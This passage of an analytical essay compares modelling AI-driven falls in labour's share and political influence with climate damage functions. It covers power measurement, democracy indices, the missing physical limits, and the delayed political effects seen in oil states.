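Climate economists can express most losses as a share of output, although they disagree about how to value a forest or a human life. Political influence has no agreed unit. Papazyan uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. For ordinary citizens, a researcher might measure how often policy follows the majority when wealthy groups want something else. The result is a number between 0 and 1, but it depends on which decisions the researcher counts.

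A democracy index is easier to use but could miss the problem. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue, politicians rely on AI for advice and to draft laws, and votes no longer change much. Such a country might still get the top score on an index based on formal institutions. If so, the calibrations from oil states measure a different loss from the one the model is supposed to forecast.

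Physics also limits warming, the input to a climate damage function. Scientists disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, but they can test their estimates against the planet's energy balance and records of past climates. No comparable law limits how far or how fast labour's share can fall, which depends on what AI can do, what it costs, what people prefer to buy from other people, and what governments allow. The 80% fall in the example might happen within 20 years or never, so a modeller has to guess the input as well as the response to it.

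The lack of physical limits could help researchers by letting evidence arrive much sooner. The world warms by about 0.27 °C per decade, so climate economists must wait a long time for new observations. If AI spreads quickly but unevenly across countries, researchers might see large changes in labour's share within a few years. A model of this coupling should therefore list the observations that would raise or lower each of its numbers and give a date for its next revision.

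Evidence about politics will probably come more slowly than evidence about wages. Most oil nationalisations took place by the mid-1970s, but in the estimates by Andersen and Ross, the effect on democracy becomes statistically clear only around 1980 and is largest in the mid-1980s. If a fall in labour's share had a similarly delayed effect, governments would still see normal democracy scores for several years after wages had dropped.
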